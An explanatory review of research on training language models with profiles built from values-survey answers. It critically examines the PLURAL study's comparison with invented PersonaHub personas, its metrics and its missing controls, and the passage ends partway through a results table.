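# Whether profiles grounded in survey answers make trained language models follow people's values more faithfully

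## What a survey-grounded profile is and what it is supposed to improve

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text until they can write plausible text of their own. By default, an assistant answers everyone in much the same way. To make it suit different people, developers can train it to adapt its replies to a profile, a short text that describes a person's values, background or preferences. This training takes thousands of profiles, which another language model usually invents. These freely generated profiles are cheap to produce, but they aren't based on real people's answers. A survey-grounded profile is based on the recorded answers of someone who took part in a survey. Training on such profiles is expected to make models follow real people's values more faithfully.

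### How a model learns to follow a profile

Developers usually put the profile in the system message, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation. A training example consists of that message, a request from the user and a reply that fits the person described. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, assembled 197,000 such examples. They took about 66,000 requests from existing datasets, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote three system messages for each request and a reply to match each message. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings. The system message describes an audience that knows basic programming and should see several ways to solve a problem, so the reply gives more than one version of the function.

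Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to use such examples. The model receives the system message and the request, and training adjusts its parameters to make the example reply more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a preference pair, which is a prompt with two replies, one of them marked as better. Before DPO, developers usually trained a second model to score replies and then used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do without the reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as close to supervised learning, with no separate scoring model to train. The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each reply y it computes a gain, g(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π(y) is the probability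 that the model in training gives to the reply and π₀(y) is the frozen copy's probability. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( β [ g(preferred) − g(other) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. Only the gap between the two gains matters, so the loss falls whether the preferred reply becomes more likely or the other one less likely.

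What a model learns from DPO therefore depends on how the two replies differ. Lee and colleagues paired the reply written for one system message with a reply that GPT-4 Turbo had written to the same request for a different message. The rejected reply is competent but suits a different user, so the model has to use the system message to tell the two apart. After SFT on the full collection, their 7-billion-parameter model Janus was tested on 921 prompts with system messages that were not in its training data. Human judges rated its replies at least as good as those of Mistral 7B Instruct, a standard model of the same size, in 75.2% of comparisons. The skill carries over to new system messages, but a language model wrote those messages too, with people checking their quality.

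### What counts as following a profile

Researchers treat this ability as part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems work for people who disagree with one another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formalises three kinds of pluralistic model. A steerably pluralistic model receives a request along with an attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and gives a reply that is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Here, pluralistic steerability means a model's ability to do this with the values of any person or group it is told to serve. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

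Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton, distributional and steerable approaches with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton reply covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and keeping things as they are. If half the population favours broad expansion, a distributional model gives that answer half the time. If a user's top priority is access for people with limited mobility, a steerable model explains that priority and keeps to it.

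### How much of a profile comes from a real person

PersonaHub, a collection from Tencent AI Lab, consists entirely of invented people. *Polypersona* (2025), which used part of it to generate synthetic survey responses, reports that it contains more than one billion personas. According to *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), PersonaHub's makers showed language models pieces of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. Each answer, a brief description of a plausible person, became a persona.

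Other developers begin with real demographic statistics and let a model fill in the rest. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built 1,586 personas from the US Census Bureau's public file of individual survey records. They sampled characteristics from the file and used GPT-4 to discard inconsistent combinations, about 8.5% of the total. They drew personality scores from published probabilities, took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended parts. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, with an income of $178,900. She is a liberal Democrat who scores extremely high on openness and gardens or reads in her free time. A real person may well share her demographic details, but nobody reported that combination of opinions and habits.

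*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a similar method, in which each individual is fictitious but the totals match the real population. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) likewise uses personas derived from census statistics as background and does not treat their attributes as anyone's true preferences. Census grounding thus determines how many retired women of each ancestry a collection contains, but not what any of them thinks. Wu and Bodhwani add that generating many distinct personas does not show how common each one is.

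Recorded opinions usually come from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run since 1981 in nearly 100 countries. As *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) explains, each national survey draws a random sample that represents the adult population, and the questions stay largely the same across countries so that answers can be compared. The seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, had 259 core questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries for that wave. The Integrated Values Survey combines these data with those of the European Values Study, a sister programme. It covers more countries but has fewer questions, because it keeps only those that both programmes asked. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a release of the combined data with 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories.

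Nearly all of these questions are closed-ended, so respondents choose from options the researchers wrote. These choices are easy to turn into text. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) rewrote each option of 253 World Values Survey questions as a first-person statement. For example, if a respondent said they felt "very secure", the statement is "I feel very secure these days." The average respondent has 242 such statements about values, plus up to 31 about background.

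### One respondent, two profiles

A profile usually has to be shorter than 242 statements. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) condensed each World Values Survey record into 59 to 70 words. The middle column below paraphrases one of these profiles, of a 68-year-old Australian man. The right-hand column is a made-up example of what a language model might write from only his age, sex and country.

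| | Survey-grounded profile | Freely generated profile |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, country | 68, male, Australia | 68, male, Australia |
| Tradition and authority | Strongly traditional, respects authority | Believes in a fair go, has little time for bosses |
| Security or self-expression | Moving from concern with survival towards self-expression | Wants a quiet, comfortable retirement |
| Trust | Generally trusts others, open to strangers | Friendly once he knows you |
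| Community | Moderately active, belongs to a few groups | Volunteers at the surf club |
| Religion | Roman Catholic, central to his identity | Not religious |

Both columns describe believable men. Each entry in the middle column comes from something a respondent told an interviewer, although the entries on tradition and self-expression condense several answers into one index and then into a phrase. The same respondent also answered many questions that the profile omits, so a researcher can hide those answers and check whether the profile helps predict them. The invented man has no other answers, so a prediction about him can be neither right nor wrong.

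However, the survey answers don't directly ground the replies. Suppose the respondent asks an assistant what to say to a granddaughter who plans to move in with her boyfriend. To make a preference pair, a developer needs one reply that the respondent would like and one that he would not. He might prefer advice on raising his religious objections kindly, or on keeping the peace at dinner. His survey record contains no choice between the two, so in practice another language model has to infer it from his answers. Those answers are stated attitudes, which are what a person says they value in general terms. The choice between replies would show a situated preference, which is what a person favours in a particular exchange. Critics of closed-ended items argue that stated attitudes and situated preferences often differ.

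### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for survey-grounded profiles combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. The profiles carry real information about people's values, beyond what age, sex and country already suggest.
2. Training on the profiles puts that information into the model.
3. The trained model then follows the profile of a new real person.

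Researchers can test the information in a profile without training a model. They put the profile in an existing model's prompt, a method called persona prompting, and compare the output with what the person said elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues, for example, gave models 50 to 200 statements from one respondent and had them choose that person's statements on 39 other questions. If a profile fails this test because it is too vague or is based on careless answers, training a model on it will do little to improve the model.

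Testing whether training puts the information into the model means comparing two models, one trained on survey-grounded profiles and the other on invented ones, with the same base model, number of examples and procedure for writing replies. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of real survey answers with PersonaHub personas comes close to this design. Good profiles can still produce poor learning, because training rewards whatever separates the preferred replies from the others. In PERSONA, for example, GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona, and the rewrite counted as preferred. The instructions also required the rewrite to be shorter, so a model could lower its loss on those pairs by writing shorter replies to everyone and ignoring the persona.

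To show that a model follows a new real person's values, researchers need people who were absent from the training data, requests of the kind users actually make, and a judge who knows independently what the person wants. Castricato and colleagues tested their personas by giving each of 80 people one of 20 personas and asking them to choose the answers they thought that character would prefer. Their choices mostly agreed with those GPT-4 made when imitating the same character. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that people and GPT-4 read the descriptions in similar ways. It doesn't show that a real person who fits the description would make those choices, because no persona corresponded to a real person who could be asked.

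Wu and Bodhwani give a formula that separates a response to a profile from a faithful response:

Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

Here H is the distribution of answers from the real people the profile describes, P₀ is the model's distribution without the profile, P₁ is its distribution with the profile, and D is a distance between distributions. A positive Δ means that the profile moved the model's answers closer to those people's. Suppose 30% of a group would answer yes to a question and the model without a profile answers yes 60% of the time. If the profile lowers the model's figure to 25%, the distance shrinks from 30 points to 5. If the profile lowers it to zero, the model's answers have changed a lot, but the distance is still 30 points and Δ is zero. A model that exaggerates a group's known leanings could produce this result. Wu and Bodhwani would also check that the effect persists when the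 profile is reworded and that the model's answers don't change on questions where groups hardly differ.

### Results that resemble profile-following

Training can also cause a fixed value shift, a change in a model's default values that persists whatever profile it receives. Agarwal and colleagues produced such shifts on purpose, to learn whether survey data could shift a model's values at all. They trained a separate model on each country's respondents and tested each model under a neutral system message. A model shifted towards Indian values will look faithful to an Indian user with typical views, but it will give the same slant to a Brazilian or to an Indian who disagrees with most compatriots. Researchers can detect this by running the trained model with no profile, then with someone else's, and checking whether the replies change.

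Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, score steering relative to a model's default. They first measure where the model stands on a trait such as agreeableness with no steering. They then add statements of principle to the system message and measure how much closer the model moves to the extreme end of the trait, as a share of the whole distance between the two extremes. A change of default alone does not raise the score, so it helps tell the two effects apart. But the target is an extreme, and few real people are that extreme, so a high score shows that a model can be steered, not that it represents any particular person accurately.

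Many studies instead measure how well models predict survey answers. Ziaei's models received a profile and a survey question and returned the predicted answer as a single number. A model may get many answers right by giving everyone the most common answer, so the share of correct answers can hide a failure to reproduce the variation within a group. Spread retention measures how much of that variation the model keeps, by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means that the two spreads are equal, and a value near 0 means that the model gave almost everyone the same answer.

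Prediction and profile-following use the same profiles, so it is easy to report an improvement in one as an improvement in the other. Castricato and colleagues caution that a model may predict users' choices accurately without being able to write replies that suit them. A model might correctly predict that the Australian respondent calls religion very important, yet give him the same advice it would give anyone when he asks about his granddaughter. Conversely, a model could give him advice he finds exactly right but be bad at predicting his confidence in the United Nations.

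## The direct comparison of real survey answers with invented personas

### What models learn from invented profiles

Training on invented profiles already teaches a model to follow new invented profiles, so survey-grounded profiles have to add something to that. Lee and colleagues measured how much the profiles contributed to their model Janus. They trained four versions from the same base model and had GPT-4 Turbo score the replies to their test prompts from 1 to 5. A version trained on ordinary helpful replies, with no system message, scored 3.88. Adding one generic system message to every training example left the score almost unchanged (3.87). Training on replies tailored to different system messages, but with those messages removed, gave 4.01, and training on both gave 4.17. So a little over half of the 0.29-point gain came from including the system message with each reply.

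Those descriptions mostly concern the form of a reply. Lee and colleagues wrote 107 short statements of what a user might value, grouped under style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote several hundred thousand more from these examples. Only harmlessness, which includes morality, is close to the subjects of a social survey, such as religion, authority, work and family. So Janus learned to use a profile, but its training did not require it to represent anyone's moral or political outlook accurately.

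Invented profiles have also become richer since 2024. *DeepPersona* (2025) introduced a two-stage generator whose personas cover more attributes than PersonaHub's and repeat one another less. On a Big Five test, which measures five broad personality traits, its invented "national citizens" deviated 17% less from real national data than citizens that a language model simulated without the generator. However, the only head-to-head test of real survey answers against invented personas used the older, less detailed PersonaHub.

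### How PLURAL turns survey answers into training data

Agarwal and colleagues ran that test with PLURAL, a dataset of preference pairs based on the Integrated Values Survey. They started with 59 groups of related questions and sorted them with a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are basic convictions and personal practices, such as belief in God or how often someone attends religious services.

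Agarwal and colleagues kept only the prescriptive groups, reasoning that the others don't tell an assistant what to recommend in a dilemma. The line is not sharp, as two coders working separately agreed on 79.7% of the groups, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. The team kept the 35 groups that either coder had called prescriptive, restored 6 more after a second look and dropped 18, leaving 41. This excluded belief in God and church attendance, although both might matter a good deal to the advice a devout user wants.

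They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the national mix of sex, age and education. For every respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers. The model wrote five preference pairs, each with a request the person might plausibly send to an assistant, a reply in line with the answers and a reply against them. They instructed the model to take sides and to argue strongly in both replies. A model then expanded each short reply to the length and tone of a normal assistant's answer, keeping its position. They assigned the work at random to GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-v3.2, and all of it was in English.

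One set of pairs is based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In the request, she says that her factory has had two accidents in a month and asks whether to join an unofficial strike. The preferred reply advises her to stay out of it and report the danger through official channels. The rejected reply argues that workers who stand together are hard to ignore. Her survey answers were about political action in general, and the language model made up the factory, the accidents and both arguments.

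Agarwal and colleagues give a total of roughly 500,000 pairs, but 2,000 respondents with five pairs for each of 41 question groups come to 410,000. They checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98% matched the direction of the respondent's answers, while 78% reflected demographic details. A few got local details wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They also tested whether the conversion to pairs had removed the differences between countries. Using the raw survey answers, a simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy. Using only a numerical summary of how the preferred replies differed from the rejected ones, it reached 78.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The pairs therefore carry a lot of information about country, though some of it may be vocabulary. The model that wrote the replies had access to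 each respondent's country and used terms such as *oyakoko*, the Japanese word for devotion to one's parents.

### Scoring a model against a country

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe). They used DPO on about 18,000 preference pairs per country and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged model. The training did not reduce general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Brazilian version scored 63.7% and the original 63.2%.

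The main test used a framework that had played no part in the training. It came from GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership that published its main results in 2004. According to the GLOBE Project, more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures took part. The results place each society on nine dimensions, including performance orientation (how far a society rewards people for improving) and power distance (how far its members accept that power should be concentrated at the top).

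*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned the nine dimensions into a benchmark for language models. It has 100 open-ended dilemmas for each dimension, 10 written by people and 90 by GPT-4. One asks whether to pay bonuses by merit or give everyone in the same role the same amount. The model decides and briefly explains, and a judge scores the reply from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. Karinshak and colleagues trusted these scores more than models' answers to the GLOBE questionnaire, because models used the rating scale in odd ways. The Chinese model GLM-4, for instance, gave high ratings to nearly everything.

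Agarwal and colleagues measure a model's distance from a country as

E = (1/9) Σ | m_d − c_d |

where the sum runs over the nine dimensions, m_d is the model's mean score on the 100 dilemmas for dimension d, and c_d is the country's GLOBE score. Lower is better. The four American models that Karinshak and colleagues tested, for example, averaged 6.2 on future orientation, which covers planning and saving. The score for the United States is 5.31, so that dimension would add about 0.9 to the sum.

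A weakness in this measure affects every result below. Managers produced c_d by rating statements on a questionnaire, while a judge produced m_d by rating written advice. Both scores run from 1 to 7, but a 5 on one need not mean the same as a 5 on the other. Neither team had people answer the dilemmas and the same judge rate their replies, so a model with zero error might still not answer as Indians would. Lee, Yi and colleagues, in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, avoid the mismatch by comparing model output with text that people wrote. GLOBE also asked managers both how their society is and how it should be, and Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which score they used, describing their target only as the country's "ground-truth" score.

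The judge is less of a worry. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, which agreed closely with two stronger models on 500 replies (a weighted kappa of at least 0.92). But for evidence of agreement with people, they relied on Karinshak and colleagues, who had tested a weighted panel of four other models. The panel's ratings differed from human ratings by 0.64 points on average over 72 replies. Averaging over 100 dilemmas largely cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. GPT-5 Mini also wrote part of the training data, so it may give higher scores to replies written in its own style.

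### The test in India

The comparison with invented personas covers only India. Agarwal and colleagues searched PersonaHub for personas containing the string "india" and found about 1,300. They used the same two steps and the same three models to generate about 5,500 pairs from these personas. They trained one adapter on 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the Indian part of PLURAL.

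| Training data | Error against India | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 PersonaHub pairs | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 survey-grounded pairs | 1.069 | 18.0% |
| All Indian survey-grounded pairs (about 18,000) | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The reductions are relative to the original model's error, so the 7.0% for personas is (1.304 − 1.213) / 1.304. Agarwal and colleagues give 18.1% for the third row, where the rounded errors give 18.0%, presumably because they used unrounded errors. At equal dataset size, the survey-grounded pairs reduced error by 0.235 points, about 2.6 times the 0.091 points for the personas. The survey-grounded model's error is 12% lower than the persona model's. The 27.7% reduction in the last row is not a fair comparison with the personas, because it also reflects more than three times as much data. That model still has 72% of the original error.

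Agarwal and colleagues conclude that survey grounding caused the improvement. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but they come from one country, one base model and apparently one training run for each dataset, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the four errors. The base model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Some of the gain in India could also come from the model drifting towards a generic cultural average. Agarwal and colleagues chose Brazil over India for a later experiment because Brazil lies further from the world's average cultural profile, so a model can't score well there by drifting towards that average.

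### Other models and other data

The later experiment used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Training on the Brazilian pairs reduced their error by 6.7% and 6.0%, respectively. With Llama, the reductions had ranged from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they reused Llama's training settings, so tuning them for Qwen might help. It's also possible that Llama had more error to correct. The persona comparison has not been repeated on Qwen, and a 6% reduction is smaller than the reduction from invented personas on Llama for India.

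Prompting reduced the error less than training did. Telling Llama which country the user came from cut it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant. Putting the country's nine GLOBE scores in the system message, with an explanation of each dimension, gave inconsistent results and often no improvement, even though these were the scores the model was supposed to match. This reflects the limits of an 8-billion-parameter model more than the limits of prompting, and a stronger model might get much closer with the same message.

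The most demanding comparison was with Community Alignment, a dataset of choices that real people made between replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked one of four replies at each turn and wrote many of the requests themselves.

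Zhang and colleagues controlled how the four replies were produced because replies that a model writes independently often leave some users with none that fits their values. They had first run a study with 15,000 people and 21 models, using the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from concern with survival to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' English replies were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and the area they covered matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, between 60% and 80% of the sets contained no traditional reply or no survival-minded one.

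To get more varied replies, the experimenters asked one model for four at once and told it that they should represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned whichever value the experimenters rewarded and beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from near 50% for models trained on independently written replies.

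PLURAL's instructions for writing pairs guarantee that the two responses in each pair conflict in values, because the model must argue for the respondent's position and then against it. Real users choose between responses for many reasons besides values, including clarity, length and accuracy. So when PLURAL beats Community Alignment, this conflict may explain as much of its advantage as the survey does.

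PLURAL did beat it on the GLOBE test. Agarwal and colleagues used only the requests that participants had written themselves, which left 53,988 training rows for India, roughly three times as many as PLURAL had, and 32,648 for Brazil, roughly twice as many. Training on these rows produced a moderate gain in India and none in Brazil. The format of the test probably helped PLURAL, since PLURAL's requests are personal dilemmas that call for a decision, much like the 900 in the benchmark, whereas people talking to an assistant raise many kinds of topics.

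### What the human evaluators judged

The automated test uses a judge model to score the replies. To complement it, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people online. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 people compared the PLURAL-trained model with the original, and in India and Brazil, another 72 compared it with the model trained on Community Alignment. Each person saw 10 dilemmas, each with two replies in random order.

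| Probability of choosing the PLURAL-trained model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Against the Community Alignment model | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

An even split would give 0.5. The overall preference over the original model is well beyond chance, but Brazil's figure is not. Against Community Alignment, only India's figure is statistically significant, and the overall 0.57 is not. The evaluators never saw replies from the PersonaHub model, so no human evidence supports the claim that real answers beat invented personas.

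For each comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also selected the 36 dilemmas, out of 900, on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This doesn't in itself favour either model, and it makes differences easier to see. But the 0.66 comes from those dilemmas, and people might hardly have told the models apart on a typical one.

The more serious limit is that evaluators were asked to choose the reply more typical of values commonly held in their country. Agarwal and colleagues preferred this wording because the group was small and unrepresentative. Of the 68 Indians, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men. They may still know roughly what most Indians think, but they may also know the stereotype. One Indian evaluator called a reply "quintessentially Indian" because it proposed a WhatsApp group to keep an extended family in touch. A reply can fit that description without suiting the person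 who reads it.

The same form asked which reply better matched the evaluator's own values. Agarwal and colleagues did not report the answers because, they said, so few people could not represent a country. Those answers would have been the more useful ones for judging whether a model serves individuals. One Japanese evaluator commented that Japanese society values harmony and unity, while they personally cared more about individual expression.

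### A model that cannot see whom it is serving

None of the PLURAL-trained models received a profile, so the gains are fixed shifts in values, as Agarwal and colleagues intended. They say they do not propose one adapter per country as the right design.

PLURAL keeps the disagreement among respondents. When Agarwal and colleagues compared how far apart people in one country were in the survey and in the generated pairs, the two distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance. But if two Indian respondents gave opposite answers about whether a mother should work, their pairs reward opposite advice for similar requests. A model given each person's profile would learn when to give which advice, while a model without one can only lean towards the more common answer or use hints in the request, such as the user's age or village.

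So the experiment bears on whether survey answers can move a model's default values towards those of a population. It doesn't test pluralistic steerability, and Janus, with its invented system messages, remains better evidence for that skill than PLURAL. A developer could combine the two approaches by turning each PLURAL respondent's demographic details and answers into a profile, putting it in the system message of that person's pairs, and testing the result on respondents left out of training.

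Averaged over the five countries, the training brought the model closer on seven of the nine dimensions, including power distance, in-group loyalty and competitiveness. It made humane orientation worse and left gender egalitarianism almost unchanged. Chat models score very high on gender egalitarianism by default. In Karinshak and colleagues' tests, the Chinese models averaged 6.2, against 3.68 for China. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that safety training makes current models resist moving towards less equal views, even where the survey pairs support them. This resistance is a failure of faithfulness in the narrow sense, but they leave open whether developers should want it.

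### How much of the gain is Indian

Agarwal and colleagues compared the five trained models with one another. The average distance between the five countries' GLOBE profiles, on the same scale as E, is 0.494, while the average distance between the five models is 0.089, so the models keep about 18% of the difference between the countries. With SFT on the preferred replies instead of DPO, the share rose to 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Since the pairs were the same, part of the loss comes from the training method. A similar narrowing appears in models trained to predict survey answers.

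This has an implication for the Indian result that Agarwal and colleagues don't spell out. The full Indian model is 0.943 from India's profile. If another country's model is the average 0.089 from the Indian model, it is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032 from India's profile. This holds because E behaves like an ordinary distance, so the direct distance can't exceed the sum of the two. A model trained on Japanese or Zimbabwean answers would then be closer to India's profile than the model trained on 5,000 Indian personas (1.213), and even closer than the one trained on 5,000 real Indian answers (1.069).

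The 0.089 is an average over ten pairs of models, and the Indian model might differ from the others more than they differ from each other. In the worst case, the other four are identical and each is 0.22 away from the Indian model. Each would then be at most 1.17 from India's profile, which is still below 1.213. These models were trained on 18,000 pairs each, so the comparison with the personas is uneven. But the arithmetic limits how much of the gain can be specific to India. The original model's error was 1.304, and a large part of the fall to 0.943 would have happened with answers from people in other countries.

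Whatever the five models share could still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary models are more secular and more individualistic than many people in all five countries they studied, so training on survey answers from almost anywhere may pull a model back towards people in general. The model would then better reflect people's values, and real respondents may be better than invented ones at producing this change. But this is different from learning what Indians think. Scoring every adapter against every country's profile would separate the two effects, but Agarwal and colleagues score each adapter only against its own country's profile.

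### What else differed between the two Indian datasets

Agarwal and colleagues describe the PersonaHub pairs and the survey pairs as differing only in the source of grounding, but changing the source also changes several other things.

The two kinds of data differ in subject matter. The survey pairs start from 41 groups of questions about values, spread evenly over the respondents, so the generated requests are often about duty, work, family, authority and the national interest. A persona comes with no question attached. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, offered PersonaHub as a way to produce many kinds of varied synthetic data. *Polypersona* lists mathematics, logical reasoning and characters for games among PersonaHub's uses. Given only a short description of a Bengaluru software tester, a model may write a request about a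 career choice or about a bug. GLOBE's dimensions are much closer to the survey's subjects than to this wider range of topics.

How much the subject matter differed depends on the instructions for the PersonaHub pairs. Agarwal and colleagues print the instructions for the survey version, which refer throughout to the user's survey questions and answers. Personas have neither, so the instructions must have been adapted for them, but the paper does not print the adapted version. If the adapted instructions called for value dilemmas just as firmly, the difference in subject matter may be small.

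The personas and the survey respondents were also selected differently. A case-insensitive search for "india" also matches Indiana, Indianapolis, the Indian Ocean and American Indians, and it can select people who don't live in India, such as a British historian of the East India Company. Agarwal and colleagues mention no further cleaning. The survey respondents, by contrast, all lived in India, in proportions of sex, age and education that matched the population. One of the published examples comes from a man over 60 with less than a primary education, who asks about switching away from rice during a drought. Web text, the source of PersonaHub's personas, probably yields few people like him.

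A fairer comparison would have used invented Indians with the same mix of sex, age and education as the survey sample, which *DeepPersona*'s generator or a census-based method could supply. The 1.213 in the table is the error for a set of personas only loosely representative of India. The gap between it and 1.069 therefore reflects every difference between that set and a proper national sample, of which the recorded answers are only one.

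### Two controls that would isolate the answers

Agarwal and colleagues could have separated the real answers from the rest with two further datasets, each made by the same two-step method.

The first control keeps the survey's questions and replaces the answers. A model would receive an Indian respondent's sex, age, education and region, and fill in likely answers to each of the 41 question groups. The rest of the procedure would stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that likewise took only the questions from the World Values Survey and had a model supply the responses. If the error were near 1.07, the advantage over PersonaHub would come from asking about values and sampling the right people, and developers could get it without a survey. If the error stayed near 1.21, the advantage would come from the recorded answers.

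The second control assigns real answers to the wrong people. Swapping answers among the 100 Indian respondents, one question group at a time, preserves how many Indians gave each answer but breaks the link to the individual, so a 70-year-old farmer might end up with a student's opinions on authority. Because the trained model never sees a profile, this shuffle should hardly change the GLOBE error. If so, the error can't serve as evidence that individual grounding matters. Answers could also be swapped between countries, so that the Indian respondents keep their demographic details but answer like Brazilians. This would test whether the national content of the answers matters. The small distances between the adapters suggest that the error would rise only a little.

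| Training data | Questions | Answers | Error against India |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaHub pairs | None | None, only a persona | 1.213 |
| Invented answers | Survey's | A model's guesses from demographic details | Not tested |
| Answers shuffled within India | Survey's | Real, from another Indian | Not tested |
| Answers shuffled between countries | Survey's | Real, from another country | Not tested |
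| Survey-grounded pairs | Survey's | The respondent's own | 1.069 |

Each of these runs would need little computation. Agarwal and colleagues trained each adapter in a single pass on one graphics processor, and 5,000 pairs per condition would match the existing comparison. Repeating each run several times would also show how much the error varies by chance, which matters because the disputed gap is only 0.144 points on a seven-point scale.

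## What happens when models are trained on survey answers

PLURAL used a language model to turn each respondent's answers into dilemmas and replies before training. Other researchers train a model directly to reproduce the recorded answers, hold out some questions or groups of people, and check how well the model predicts the held-out answers. Few of these experiments include a model trained on invented answers, so they can't settle the comparison with PersonaHub. But most of them put a profile in the prompt, which PLURAL's training did not, so they test whether a model can predict a person's opinion on a new subject from a description of that person.

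### Earlier survey fine-tuning

In 2023, Kim and Lee trained a language model on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Ziaei reports that their model predicted people's opinions well for years in which the survey had omitted a question, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse on questions the survey had never asked.

Two larger collections followed in 2025. SubPOP, by Suh and colleagues, contains 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 subgroups. Training on SubPOP moves the model's probability for each option towards the share of the subgroup that chose that option. SocSci210, by Kolluri and colleagues, contains 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. According to Ziaei, the strongest model trained on SocSci210 matched human answers in unseen studies 26%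 better than its base model.

Trained models can improve on average and still make large errors on particular questions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on SubPOP to estimate the mean answers to two questions from the same Pew panel, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. The estimates were off by 45% and 33% respectively, while random guessing was off by 2% and 62%. On daily calorie intake, a subject far from opinion polling, the SubPOP models were off by 181%. Correcting the estimates with real answers from 100 people cut the average error to about 3%. This correction shifts the mean without changing any simulated answer, so it can't help a model that has to follow one person's profile.

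Newer studies set models harder tasks. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes tests on unseen questions and unseen respondent backgrounds. In *Aplaud* (2026), the model has to predict one person's answers to new questions from that person's earlier answers.

### Fifteen questions to learn from and six to predict

Ziaei's experiment covers values in 12 countries. Each prompt paired one of the short profiles described earlier with one World Values Survey question. Ziaei used 15 questions for training, on subjects such as happiness, trust in neighbours, the importance of God and whether divorce is justifiable. The six test questions were about:

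- the importance of family
- whether men make better political leaders than women
- confidence in religious institutions
- confidence in the government
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife

The split separated questions, and all 12 countries appeared in the training data.

Ziaei trained two open models, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Tulu 3 with 70 billion, on 100,000 respondent–question pairs, and tested them on 10,000. Under SFT, Qwen learned to reproduce the respondent's answer. Under DPO, the preferred reply was the respondent's own answer, and the rejected reply was a different answer someone else gave to the same question. Ziaei also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs. Qwen produced eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured those whose reward was above the average for the eight.

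| Predictor | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread retention before | Spread retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, SFT | 38.4 | 52.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
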